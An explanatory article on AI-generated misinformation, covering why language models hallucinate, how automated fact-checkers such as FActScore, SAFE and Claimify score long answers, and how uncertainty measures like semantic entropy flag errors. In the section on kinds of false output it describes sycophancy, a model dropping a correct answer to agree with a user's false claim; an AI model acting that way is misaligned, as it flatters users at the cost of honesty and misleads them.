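# AI-Generated Misinformation: Fact-Checking, Evaluation and Transparency About Limits

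## What counts as AI-generated misinformation, and why do language models produce it?

A language model is a program that generates text one word at a time by calculating what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, and so do the summaries that search engines place above their results. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) cites a survey in which at least 46% of Americans reported using AI tools to find information. The answers these tools give usually read well, whether or not they are true. Air Canada's chatbot misled a customer about bereavement fares, with legal consequences, and lawyers have submitted court filings with citations that a chatbot made up.

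AI-generated misinformation consists of false or misleading statements that a language model produces, whether or not anyone intended to deceive.

### Errors without intent

Researchers and policymakers have no agreed vocabulary for false information, as Digital Watch's *Navigating disinformation* notes, but most definitions depend on intent. Digital Watch defines misinformation as incorrect or misleading information that people share without meaning to deceive. Disinformation is deliberate, and UCLA's *Misinformation Versus Disinformation*, which draws on a UNESCO handbook for journalists, describes it as an often orchestrated attempt to confuse or manipulate people with dishonest information.

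A model's ordinary mistake counts as misinformation rather than disinformation because nobody intended it. In February 2025, Google's AI Overview, the summary at the top of its search results, presented an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact, though Google did not mean to mislead anyone. If a person uses a model to write a false story and then spreads it on purpose, that is disinformation.

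The term "misinformation" fits AI errors a little awkwardly, since the usual spreader of misinformation is a person who believes it, and on Shao's account a model has neither beliefs about the matter nor intentions. Shao therefore uses a broader definition, under which misinformation is any content that contradicts the best available evidence, whatever its cause, and disinformation is the deliberate part of it. The essay opens by calling AI errors a distinct form of misinformation but ends by calling them something different from misinformation. Only the opening position follows from the definition. Shao's point about remedies is stronger. Many existing measures against misinformation assume a communicator with motives, and a model has no motives to appeal to.

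A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model presents as fact. A claim is a single statement that someone can check as true or false. For example, a sentence in a biography might say that a man was born in Seattle in 1982 and earned his doctorate at Stanford in 2008. That sentence makes four claims, and any of them can be wrong while the others are right.

### Four kinds of false output

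The clearest case is an invented fact. In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026). ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude described an investment fund on the New York Stock Exchange, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". PGGB can stand for the Production Guild of Great Britain.

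A model can also misreport material the user supplies, such as a contract to summarise or a recording to transcribe. OpenAI's speech-to-text system Whisper inserted invented passages into transcripts of medical conversations. *Fostering effective hybrid human-LLM reasoning and decision making* calls this a failure of faithfulness and distinguishes it from a failure of factuality, which concerns the world outside the text. A summary can be faithful to its source and still be false, for example if it accurately repeats the claims of a satirical article.

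Other false statements were once true. Suppose a model's training text ends in June and a country elects a new president in July. If a user asks in September who the president is, the model may name the predecessor as the current president. A checker needs dated evidence to expose this error, because many older documents will support the answer.

Finally, a model may go along with a user's false claim, which researchers call sycophancy. Suppose a model correctly gives Canberra as the capital of Australia, the user objects that it is Sydney, and the model generates an apology and changes its answer to Sydney. Missing knowledge cannot explain that error, since the model had already given the right answer.

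### How developers train a model

In pretraining, the first of two main training stages, the model processes a very large body of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every token, which may be a fragment of a word). The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the word that actually came next more probable. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual word. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6, so the penalty is large when the model all but rules out a word that does occur. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that the text has no labels marking statements as true or false.

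The result is a base model, which can continue any text plausibly and can produce a whole answer by repeatedly predicting the next word.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers and further training makes the answers they prefer more likely. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), the notes of a lecture at MIT, lists reducing hallucinations as one aim of post-training, for instance by getting the model to express uncertainty. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the 2026 paper, cites evidence that post-training makes models less prone to repeat common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

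### Why error-free text still produces errors

Models reproduce misconceptions of that sort from their training text. The 2026 paper sets this cause aside by assuming that the pretraining text contains no falsehoods. It then compares two tasks to prove that a base model will still generate some.

One task is to generate a valid statement. The other is to recognise one. Imagine a test in which half the statements come from the (true) training text and half are false statements picked at random, and the task is to sort them. Any base model can serve as the sorter. Look up the probability that the model gives to a statement, and call the statement valid if this exceeds 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. Kalai and colleagues prove that

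generation error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements. It is usually much smaller than |E|. For example, a person has one correct birthday and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and those statements' share of the training text. When both corrections are small, a base model generates errors at least about twice as often as it misclassifies statements as valid or invalid.

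The factor of two arises because false statements make up half the test. The sorter misclassifies any false statement that the model rates above the threshold, and each one adds 1/(2|E|) to the misclassification rate. But the model generates that statement with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much. The sorter also misclassifies true statements that fall below the threshold. A calibrated model gives low-rated statements, as a group, the same total probability that they have in the training text. The true ones can account for very little of it, because they are few and each gets at most 1/|E|, so the rest must go to false statements.

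Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If a model gave its high-rated statements too much or too little total probability, simply rescaling those probabilities would lower the training penalty. OpenAI's measurements are consistent with this, as the pretrained version of GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions.

Base models can be expected to make errors where true and false statements are hard to tell apart. They rarely misspell words, because spelling follows patterns. OpenAI compares the problem to labeling photographs of pets. A program can learn to label them "cat" or "dog", but no program, however advanced, could label them with the animal's birthday.

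### Facts that appear only once

The theory gives a minimum error rate for facts without a pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the pretraining text, we should expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong.

The link between how many facts appear only once in the training text and how often a model is wrong rests on an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. If one in five of a birdwatcher's sightings is of a species she has recorded only once, then roughly one in five of her next sightings will be of a new species. Similarly, the number of birthdays that appear only once indicates how many are missing from the training text. A calibrated base model generates statements about those missing birthdays about as often as they would come up, and it will nearly always pick the wrong date because there are 365 to choose from. Country capitals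 appear many times in the training text, and models seldom get them wrong.

The exact theorem subtracts a few terms from the 20%. One is about half a percentage point for birthdays. Another is (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. This is also about half a point with a billion examples, but with a million it is nearly 12 points, and the guaranteed minimum error rate falls below 8%. The theorem also subtracts the model's miscalibration. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is barely above the share of facts seen only once in training, so the bound cannot be raised much.

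The result depends on several assumptions:

- The training text is free of errors.
- Each fact is arbitrary, so that no other fact gives a clue to it, and there is only one way to write it.
- Questions come up as often in use as they do in the training text.
- The model is calibrated in the sense of a small δ.

Real training text contains errors and states facts in many ways, and Kalai and colleagues expect both to raise the error rate. The condition that facts be arbitrary is more restrictive. A model can learn to compare two decimal numbers it has never seen together, because a rule settles the answer. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to the original 2024 version of the theorem, which treated every unseen statement as equally likely to be true. They show that under that assumption,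 a model could practically never state a truth that was missing from its training text. Yet when they trained models on materials science and genomics, the models recovered results from after their knowledge cutoffs, and recovered more when the training data contained more facts that appeared only once. Some guesses about unseen facts are therefore good, at least in fields where facts follow patterns, which birthdays don't.

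Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested this prediction. They trained very simple models, which choose each item from the one before it, on 10,000 statements about films, and varied the share of facts that appeared only once. As that share went from 0% to 100%, the rate of false statements rose, as predicted, from about 0% to about 50%. This is half the increase the birthday example suggests, which the theorem permits because miscalibration grew along with the once-seen share. They then fine-tuned four small language models on invented biographies, and again fewer once-seen facts meant fewer errors. In one of these models, they repeated 5% of the training examples ten times in the last part of training, which made the model less calibrated and cut its false statements by roughly 40%. In two others, the same late repetition worsened the results, and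 only early repetition helped, by 8 to 10%. Because these are small models trained on tidy facts, the 20% figure is more useful for explaining where errors come from than for predicting how often any commercial chatbot will make them.

The once-seen argument does not explain all of these errors, either. Books and articles tend to appear many times, in reference lists, on personal web pages and in library catalogues, yet invented references are a notorious kind of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the fault may lie in the model itself, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Similarly, in ten trials DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, probably in part because such models process chunks of words instead of letters. The argument also does not explain the outdated president or the switch from Canberra to Sydney.

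### Why errors are not inevitable

Shao calls hallucinations "structurally inevitable", whereas OpenAI lists their inevitability among common misconceptions. The theorem favours OpenAI's view, because its bound applies only to the extent that a model is calibrated to its training text, and developers don't have to keep it calibrated that way after pretraining. A program that looks up answers in a fixed database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise outputs "I don't know" never hallucinates, and neither does one that outputs "I don't know" to everything. The bound allows both programs because their δ is large. Post-training can teach a model to decline to answer in this way, which is called abstention.

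Kalai and colleagues accept the consequence that a well-behaved assistant should be poorly calibrated, in the sense that its output should no longer mirror the training text. Such a model can still be calibrated in the more familiar sense, where 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right.

A model that declines to answer whenever it might be wrong also withholds answers that would have been right. Developers' tolerance for losing those answers depends partly on how they score their models, and most scoring methods give no credit for "I don't know".

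Others can deal with the remaining errors at three points. Before release, developers can test a model and use the results to reduce its errors. After the model generates an answer, software or a person can check its claims against evidence and catch the false ones. When someone reads the answer, a disclosure of what the system cannot do reliably can warn them that it may be wrong.

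## How does an automated fact-checker test an answer against evidence?

An automated fact-checker is software, usually built on a language model, that judges whether evidence supports a claim. Most checkers for long answers split the answer into claims, reword each claim so that it makes sense on its own, discard claims that can't be checked, search for evidence, judge each remaining claim and combine the verdicts. Some systems merge steps or reorder the early ones.

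Suppose a user asks a chatbot about Ingrid Solberg, an invented glaciologist, and gets this answer:

> Ingrid Solberg was born in Bergen in 1948 and studied glaciers. In 1979 she became the first woman to lead a winter expedition for the Nordic Ice Institute, which gave her its medal in 1986. Her books are a delight to read.

Suppose also that Solberg was really born in 1946, and that the other facts are right. A perfect checker would find one error.

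### From an answer to a list of claims

The checker first prompts a language model to break each sentence into short statements that contain one piece of information each. The first sentence about Solberg yields three (her birthplace, birth year and field), the second two and the third one. The same software can split the same text differently when it is run again. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) ran one extraction program twice on the same answers and got identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them.

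Next, each statement has to make sense on its own. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) gives the example of a sentence saying that Albert Einstein published special relativity in 1905 "and received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921". Splitting it at the "and" leaves a claim that begins with "He", so the software puts Einstein's name back. Other missing context is harder to restore than names. In the Solberg example, the checker makes its first mistake at this step. It replaces "she" with "Ingrid Solberg" but drops the institute, which leaves "Ingrid Solberg was the first woman to lead a winter expedition", a false claim that is much bolder than the one in the answer.

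The checker then discards statements it cannot verify. According to *VeriFastScore* (2025), a verifiable claim describes a single event or state, includes the details of time and place that identify it, and can be compared with a reliable source. The statement that Solberg's books are a delight is a matter of taste, so the checker discards it and keeps the other five claims.

### From claims to a score

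Retrieval means fetching documents, from the web or a fixed collection, for a model or checker to use as evidence. The checker turns each claim into a search query and keeps the top results, often just the snippets the search engine displays. It makes its second mistake at this step because the snippet shows only the top of the long page of medal winners on the institute's website, so the checker finds nothing about Solberg's medal.

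A language model now receives each claim together with its evidence and labels it supported, contradicted or lacking enough evidence.

| Claim as extracted | Evidence found | Verdict | Original statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solberg was born in Bergen | Museum biography | Supported | True |
| Solberg was born in 1948 | Museum biography gives 1946 | Contradicted | False |
| Solberg studied glaciers | Museum biography | Supported | True |
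| Solberg was the first woman to lead a winter expedition | Another woman led one in 1932 | Contradicted | True |
| The Nordic Ice Institute gave Solberg its medal in 1986 | None | Not enough evidence | True |

Every verdict fits the claim and the evidence that the model received, yet two of the five are wrong about the answer.

Fact-checkers usually combine the verdicts into factual precision, the share of claims that the evidence supports. Solberg's biography scores 2/5, or 40%, although four of its five claims are true. Many scoring methods label both contradicted claims and claims without evidence "unsupported", so the unsupported share (here 60%) can be much higher than the claim-level error rate, the share of claims that are false (here 20%). A stricter rule passes a text only if every claim passes. Solberg's biography would fail that rule even with perfect checking, because the birth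 year is wrong.

### FActScore

This way of scoring long answers goes back to Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*. They found whole sentences too coarse a unit. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported pieces with unsupported ones. If a checker marked every such sentence as false, a mostly correct biography could score as badly as a mostly invented one. They therefore counted "atomic facts", which are statements with one piece of information each. (The term includes false statements.)

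They also decided to measure support from a chosen source instead of truth in general. For an answer *y*,

f(y) = atomic facts in y that the source supports / all atomic facts in y

A model's FActScore is the average share of facts in its answers that the source supports, with each answer weighted equally and refusals left out. Min and colleagues assume that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally and that the source does not contradict itself. They chose biographies and Wikipedia because these meet the conditions reasonably well. The conditions would not hold for a debate about economic policy.

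For the human version of the score, three systems wrote biographies of 183 people. Freelancers corrected a machine-made list of atomic facts for each biography, and others checked every fact against English Wikipedia. Two people labelled a tenth of the data, and they agreed on 96% of the facts from InstructGPT, 90% from ChatGPT and 88% from PerplexityAI, which searches the web. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI 71.5%, though all three systems are now long out of date. Checking each answer cost $4 because answers contained 26 to 41 facts on average.

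In the automated version, one language model splits the answer into separate facts, and a search program fetches Wikipedia passages for each fact. Another model receives the passages and the fact, followed by "True or False?", and the verdict is whichever word it rates as more probable. With the best setup for each system, the automated score came within 2 percentage points of the human score. Min and colleagues then scored 6,500 biographies that would have cost $26,000 to check by hand.

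The 2-point figure describes the average score, in which a false fact marked as supported cancels out a true fact marked as unsupported. ChatGPT judged single facts better than a smaller model based on LLaMA, but its average was less accurate for two of the three systems because most of its mistakes were in the same direction (accepting unsupported facts). A checker can therefore rank models well and still be unreliable at identifying which sentence of an answer is wrong.

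### SAFE and its corrections

In 2024, Wei and colleagues introduced SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, which uses Google Search instead of Wikipedia, so it can check answers on many more subjects. It splits an answer into claims with an extended version of FActScore's prompt, rewrites vague references, and drops claims that are irrelevant to the question. For each remaining claim, a model writes up to five search queries, using the results so far to refine the next one. The top three results for each query become the evidence. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) reused SAFE's prompt for judging claims because SAFE's verdicts had agreed strongly with human annotators' verdicts.

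SAFE removes the cost of human labour but needs a lot of computation. In *ElementCheck*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) measured an average of 94 claims and 125 language-model calls per answer. In *EAVer*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) counted 107 searches per answer for SAFE and 36 for FActScore. Much of this work is duplicated because related claims need the same pages. One page about Solberg could settle her birthplace, birth year and field, but a checker that treats each claim separately looks for it three times. Zheng and colleagues trained a model to group related claims, search only when it is unsure about a group, and reuse what it finds. It needed about three searches per answer and was more accurate than the best search-based alternative on both of their test sets.

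Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, objected that both FActScore and SAFE treat every statement as checkable, and built a program, VeriScore, that extracts only verifiable claims. Metropolitansky and Larson tested SAFE and VeriScore on answers from Microsoft Copilot, after people had labelled 6,490 sentences by whether they contained a factual claim. VeriScore correctly extracted nothing from 98% of the sentences without a factual claim, while SAFE did so for only 6.5%. But VeriScore's claims covered only 56% of the checkable details in the answers, compared with 87% for SAFE, and later steps cannot catch a false detail that was never extracted.

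Another weakness is that SAFE relies on search snippets. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) gives the example of a claim that Antonio Gasalla appeared in numerous plays during his career. Several paragraphs of his Wikipedia article support this, but the snippets did not show them, so SAFE marked the claim as unsupported, the same failure as with Solberg's medal. Extra searches do not always help. Repeated and misleading snippets led SAFE to conclude that the film *City of God* had 50 Academy Award nominations. Another checker got it right with a single query by processing the top five results more carefully.

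### Why precision needs a recall term

A model can raise its precision by writing less. If the chatbot had answered only "Ingrid Solberg studied glaciers", it would have scored 100%. Amatya and colleagues saw this happen when they trained a small Llama model with five methods meant to make models more factual. After training with one of them, FAITH, the model's biographies contained 0.6 claims on average. Their precision was 37.4%, slightly above the 35.1% from before this training, when the biographies had about 28 claims, 12 of them supported.

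F1 at K corrects for this. Let S be the number of supported claims in an answer, T the total number of claims, and K the number of supported claims that a good answer should contain. Then

- precision: P = S/T
- recall: R = S/K, or 1 if S is larger than K
- F1@K = 2PR/(P + R), or 0 if S is 0

This formula is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either is low. If K = 8 and the checker makes no mistakes, Solberg's biography has P = 0.8 and R = 0.5, which gives an F1@K of 0.62. The one-sentence answer has P = 1 but R = 0.125, which gives 0.22. In the experiment by Amatya and colleagues, who set K to 20 for biographies, FAITH had a recall of 1.9%, compared with 47.2% for the untrained model, and the lowest F1@K of all the models.

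K is somewhat arbitrary. According to *Only Say What You Know* (2026), VeriScore by convention sets K to the median number of supported claims in the answers of all the models being compared, so a model's score depends partly on its competitors. Amatya and colleagues found that changing the competitors could move F1@K by more than 0.1 for the same answers, so scores from studies with different values of K are not comparable.

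The recall term also counts claims without regard to their value. A model can raise its score by adding true but irrelevant statements, and about two fifths of the long answers in the same experiment contained some. When Amatya and colleagues filtered out the irrelevant statements, precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on other factual prompts. These figures are upper limits on the effect, since the filter also removed some relevant claims.

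An answer can contain many supported claims and still be incomplete. Min and colleagues show a biography of Mary I of England that has high precision but never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. Some newer methods compare an answer with a list of facts it should contain. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) argues that even these methods treat an answer as a flat list of separate facts, which cannot represent how the facts are ordered or grouped.

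### How small claims lose their context

Splitting a long claim into smaller ones helps because the evidence for its parts may lie in different documents. Each smaller claim needs less evidence, and a verdict on it shows exactly where an error is. But any split can remove words that determined what the claim meant, as when the claim about Solberg's expedition no longer mentioned its institute.

Metropolitansky and Larson give two examples of claims that lose their context when a program extracts them. In the first, a program might extract "John Smith supports government regulations" from a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles. A search could then find Smith opposing healthcare regulation, and the checker would reject a statement that was accurate about the podcast. In the second, a sentence that calls a man named Miller the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies becomes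 "Miller has been described as an architect". A web page about a different Miller, who designs buildings, would support that claim, so the checker would reach the right verdict from irrelevant evidence.

Claimify, a program that extracts claims from an answer, handles each sentence in three stages. A language model first removes anything that can't be checked. It then looks for ambiguity, such as an unclear "they" or "next year", and tries to resolve it from the question and the surrounding sentences. If readers would probably not agree on the meaning, Claimify drops the sentence. Finally, it writes out the claims and puts inferred context in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]".

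Metropolitansky and Larson compared Claimify with other programs on 396 Copilot answers:

| Measure | Claimify | SAFE | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that follow from the original text | 99.0% | 96.6% | 99.2% |
| Checkable details covered | 87.6% | 87.4% | 56.1% |
| Sentences without a factual claim correctly left out | 88.3% | 6.5% | 97.9% |
| Claims whose verdict conflicts with the full-context version | 11.5% | 12.5% | 11.9% |

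For the last row, the researchers wrote a second version of each claim with all the missing context, searched Google separately for evidence on both versions, and compared the verdicts. Claimify is a clear advance because it combines SAFE's coverage with most of VeriScore's ability to leave out opinions. It has done much less about lost context, which still affects the verdict on roughly one claim in nine. Out of caution, it also drops an ambiguous sentence entirely, even if part of the sentence is clear and checkable, and so misses any error in that part.

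Language models did most of the grading in this comparison. The researchers reviewed samples of about 80 items for each measure and mostly agreed with the grades, so the large differences are more trustworthy than the one-point gaps in the last row.

### When splitting helps and when it harms

If context matters this much, a checker might do better to leave some claims whole. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes the evidence on splitting as mixed. In *QuanTemp* (2024), splitting raised macro-F1 on numerical claims by 31.6%. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each possible verdict, where F1 combines the share of such verdicts that are right with the share of such cases that the checker finds. But *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that splitting made the checking of numerical claims worse, because some of the resulting questions concerned side issues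 and the model's reasoning followed them. *MiniCheck* (2024) reported almost no change for GPT-4 and mixed results for specialised checkers, at two to four times the cost.

Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, offer an explanation, which is that splitting helps only if each small claim comes with its own evidence. They took 399 rumours that had spread on Twitter during breaking news, split them into 1,169 smaller claims, and had annotators mark the passages in news articles that settled each one. A language model then judged whether the rumours were true or false under several conditions:

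| What the model received | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Whole rumour, all evidence | 0.56 |
| Small claims with correct verdicts, all evidence repeated for each | 0.59 |
| Small claims with correct verdicts, each with its own passages | 0.63 |
| Small claims without verdicts, each with its own passages | 0.55 |

The improvement to 0.63 supports the explanation, but people had supplied both the passages and the verdicts on the small claims. Without those verdicts, the advantage disappeared. When a model supplied the verdicts, macro-F1 was 0.60 with matched passages and 0.43 with all the evidence repeated. On MMM-Fact, a general fact-checking collection in which nobody had matched evidence to small claims, splitting lowered macro-F1 from 0.76 to 0.69. On a smaller set of claims about COVID-19, splitting made no clear difference. A working checker has to find the right passages and judge the small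 claims by itself, so its conditions resemble these less favourable ones.

The rule for combining verdicts can cause further errors. If a claim passes only when all its fragments pass, wrongly rejecting one fragment is enough to reject a true claim. Suppose a checker correctly accepts 95% of true fragments and its mistakes are independent. A true claim split into five fragments then passes only 77% of the time (0.95⁵). *AtomCite* (2026) reports a mild form of this problem when checking claims against cited pages. Splitting the claims further under the same strict rule lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 1.8 points, though for one of the three models tested the drop could have been due to chance.

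How finely to split an answer into claims is a separate choice. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) argues that fixed splitting rules work poorly when claims vary in how much information they contain, and trains a model, DyDecomp, to decide when to split. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) instead rewarded a model both for well-formed claims and for correct verdicts from the checker that used them. Across six test settings, their model produced 8.1 claims per input on average and reached a macro-F1 of 71.8%. FActScore's prompt produced 22.9 claims and reached 65.5%, while DyDecomp produced 1.7 and reached about 66%. Moderate splitting may help, but the number of claims cannot explain the whole difference, because VeriScore's prompt produced 8.3 claims and still scored two points lower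 than their model.

ElementCheck, a program by Wang and colleagues, decides for each sentence whether to check it whole or in parts. It first links any two people, places, dates or things that the sentence connects. If the links form one compact network, it checks the sentence whole. If the network falls into separate pieces, or some items are more than three links apart, it checks the connections one by one and searches again for evidence on any it could not settle. It uses the full sentence as context throughout.

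ElementCheck was tested using human-labelled claims from 380 answers, matched back to 5,020 original sentences. On the 2,468 sentences that ElementCheck, VeriScore and a third program had all checked, ElementCheck's balanced accuracy (its average accuracy across the labels) was 57% with three labels, compared with 52% for VeriScore. With two labels, supported and unsupported, both scored about 74%. The gain therefore comes from separating contradicted claims from those that lack evidence. That distinction is useful because a reader would treat "this is wrong" differently from "nothing was found". ElementCheck also needed fewer model calls per answer, 26 compared with 45 for VeriScore.

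*The Warrant Gap* (2026) still splits the claim, but then reassesses the evidence for each fragment in the context of the full claim. This would have prevented the error about Solberg's expedition, because the model would have had the words "for the Nordic Ice Institute" when it made its decision. On present evidence, keeping the original sentence available seems a safer default than splitting everything as finely as possible.

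### A supplied document or the open web

A checker can compare an answer with a supplied document, such as the contract behind a summary or the pages that a chatbot cites. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) describes a system that checks a chatbot's answers against the documents the chatbot retrieved to write them. The system extracts claims from an answer without access to the documents, so that the documents' wording cannot influence the claims. It then compares each claim with overlapping chunks of the text, and finally with the whole text, because some claims need evidence from several places.

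Such a check measures only whether an answer is faithful to a document, so it cannot detect whether the document itself is false. Google's AI Overview about microscopic bees would pass if the checker compared it with the April Fool's story.

A web search can expose a false document if better sources exist and rank highly enough for the checker to find them, but it cannot confirm a true fact that isn't on the web. If the institute had published its list of medal winners only in a printed yearbook, better searching could not have confirmed Solberg's medal, and VeriScore would have given the claim the same label as a false one.

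The choice of source can matter more than the choice of model. Amatya and colleagues checked the claims in biographies first against web search results and then against the person's Wikipedia article. The article supported only two fifths of the claims that the web supported. Precision fell by about 20 points for the models that wrote long answers, and their ranking changed. Human checkers face the same problem. Min and colleagues' annotators rejected the claim that Zamfir Arbore had worked for the newspaper *Românul*. The claim appears in Wikipedia's article on the newspaper but not in its article on him.

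An automated fact-checker can't catch some errors with either kind of source. Solberg's biography could mislead even if every statement in it were true, for example if it mentioned the medal but not that the institute later withdrew it. *SoK* treats this as a limit on checking by logic, because readers can infer more than the statements support.

Thin coverage of obscure subjects is a particular problem because models also make more mistakes about them. In Min and colleagues' study, ChatGPT's factual precision fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. Part of that fall may be because obscure people have shorter Wikipedia articles, which support fewer true claims. When there is no written evidence to check a claim against, a fact-checker can only look for signs of uncertainty in the model that produced it.

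## Can a model's own uncertainty reveal its errors?

When a chatbot writes an answer, it picks each word partly at random, favouring the more probable ones, so the same question can produce different answers. If the training text states a fact many times, one answer usually gets nearly all the probability, and repeated attempts agree. If the model has to guess, several answers share the probability, and the attempts differ. Disagreement between attempts is therefore a sign that an answer may be wrong, and checking for it doesn't require an outside source.

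### SelfCheckGPT

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) describes a checker based on this idea. It needs only a model's text, which mattered because ChatGPT users could not see its word probabilities. The model writes an answer once and then 20 more times with more randomness. For each sentence of the original, a language model judges whether each new version supports it. The sentence's score is the fraction of new versions judged not to support it, so a score of 0.9 means 18 of the 20 did not.

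Manakul and colleagues tested error-detection methods on 238 Wikipedia-style passages by GPT-3, mostly about people. Annotators found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. The researchers scored each method by its average precision, the share of flagged sentences that contain errors, averaged as the method flags more sentences. Random flagging would score 73, GPT-3's word probabilities scored up to 87.5, and SelfCheckGPT scored 93.4.

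It was harder to pick out wholly invented sentences in passages that were otherwise partly right. SelfCheckGPT scored 53 on this task, compared with 30 for random flagging. The score rose to 65 when the sentences were checked against the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article instead of the 20 extra versions. Comparing repeated answers is therefore useful when there is no real evidence to check against, but checking against real evidence works better.

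The method also requires a lot of computation. Checking a passage of eight sentences, the average here, takes 20 extra passages and 160 judgments. With only four extra passages, the method ranked whole passages nearly as well, with a correlation with human scores of 0.76 instead of 0.78.

### Semantic entropy

Answers can differ in wording and still agree. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published in *Nature*, therefore measured disagreement in meaning. Their method samples ten answers to a question and puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" belong together when the question asks for France's capital. A language model makes these judgments. The semantic entropy is then

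H = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

where the sum runs over the groups and p(c) is the probability of group c. The full version calculates p(c) from the model's word probabilities. A simpler version uses the share of sampled answers in each group and works about as well.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot ten times when Ingrid Solberg, the invented glaciologist, was born. Seven answers give 1948, two give 1946 and one gives 1950. Then

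H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80

Ten different years would give the maximum entropy of 2.30, and ten answers of 1948 would give the minimum of 0. But Solberg was born in 1946, so those ten identical answers would all be wrong. Semantic entropy detects guesses but does not detect errors that a model makes consistently. Farquhar and colleagues say they aim to detect only "confabulations", wrong answers that change from one attempt to the next for no good reason.

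The researchers tested semantic entropy on six open models, using five sets of questions that included trivia, life sciences and arithmetic. Their main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect method 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning and 0.70 for a method that asks the model whether its answer is true. The 0.79 covers all wrong answers, including those a model gives consistently, so a large part of these models' errors must have been guesses.

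Long answers need an extra step because two biographies of the same person may cover different facts. For each of 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and the claim's score was the average entropy over its questions. These scores again identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 directly whether the claims were true.

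Entropy can be high even when all of a model's answers are correct. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, some answers gave the launch date of a television service as 1 October 1998 and others gave only the year. The method put them in separate groups although all were right. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) describes a broader version of this problem, in which a question has several valid answers. A model asked several times to name a Nordic capital could answer "Oslo", "Helsinki" and "Stockholm" without making a mistake.

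Much of the later work reduces the computation needed. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) estimates the entropy from the model's internal state, which avoids generating repeated answers but loses some accuracy. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) matches the performance of earlier estimates with 41% fewer samples on average. In *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) score a single answer by combining its average and highest word-level uncertainty. Across eight sets of questions and ten models, they found no statistically significant difference between this score and methods that sample many answers. For short answers, repeated sampling may no longer be worth the extra computation.

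### Errors that repeated answers share

Uncertainty estimates that take less computation do not help with consistent errors. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled 15 more answers to each question that a model had got wrong. They called the error self-consistent if every answer had the same meaning. Across nine models, the larger ones made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. So as models improve, a growing share of their remaining errors are ones that sampling misses.

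Tan and colleagues then tested detection methods on four models, three of them from the same nine. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for inconsistent errors and 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent ones. The low scores for self-consistent errors are almost guaranteed by the definition, since an error counts as self-consistent only if the answers agree. More surprisingly, detectors trained on the models' internal states also did worse on self-consistent errors in every test.

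A second model can help detect errors that a model makes consistently. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues had a second model process each answer and trained a detector on that second model's internal state. Adding this detector improved the AUROC for self-consistent errors in all 16 comparisons, by 0.01 to 0.10.

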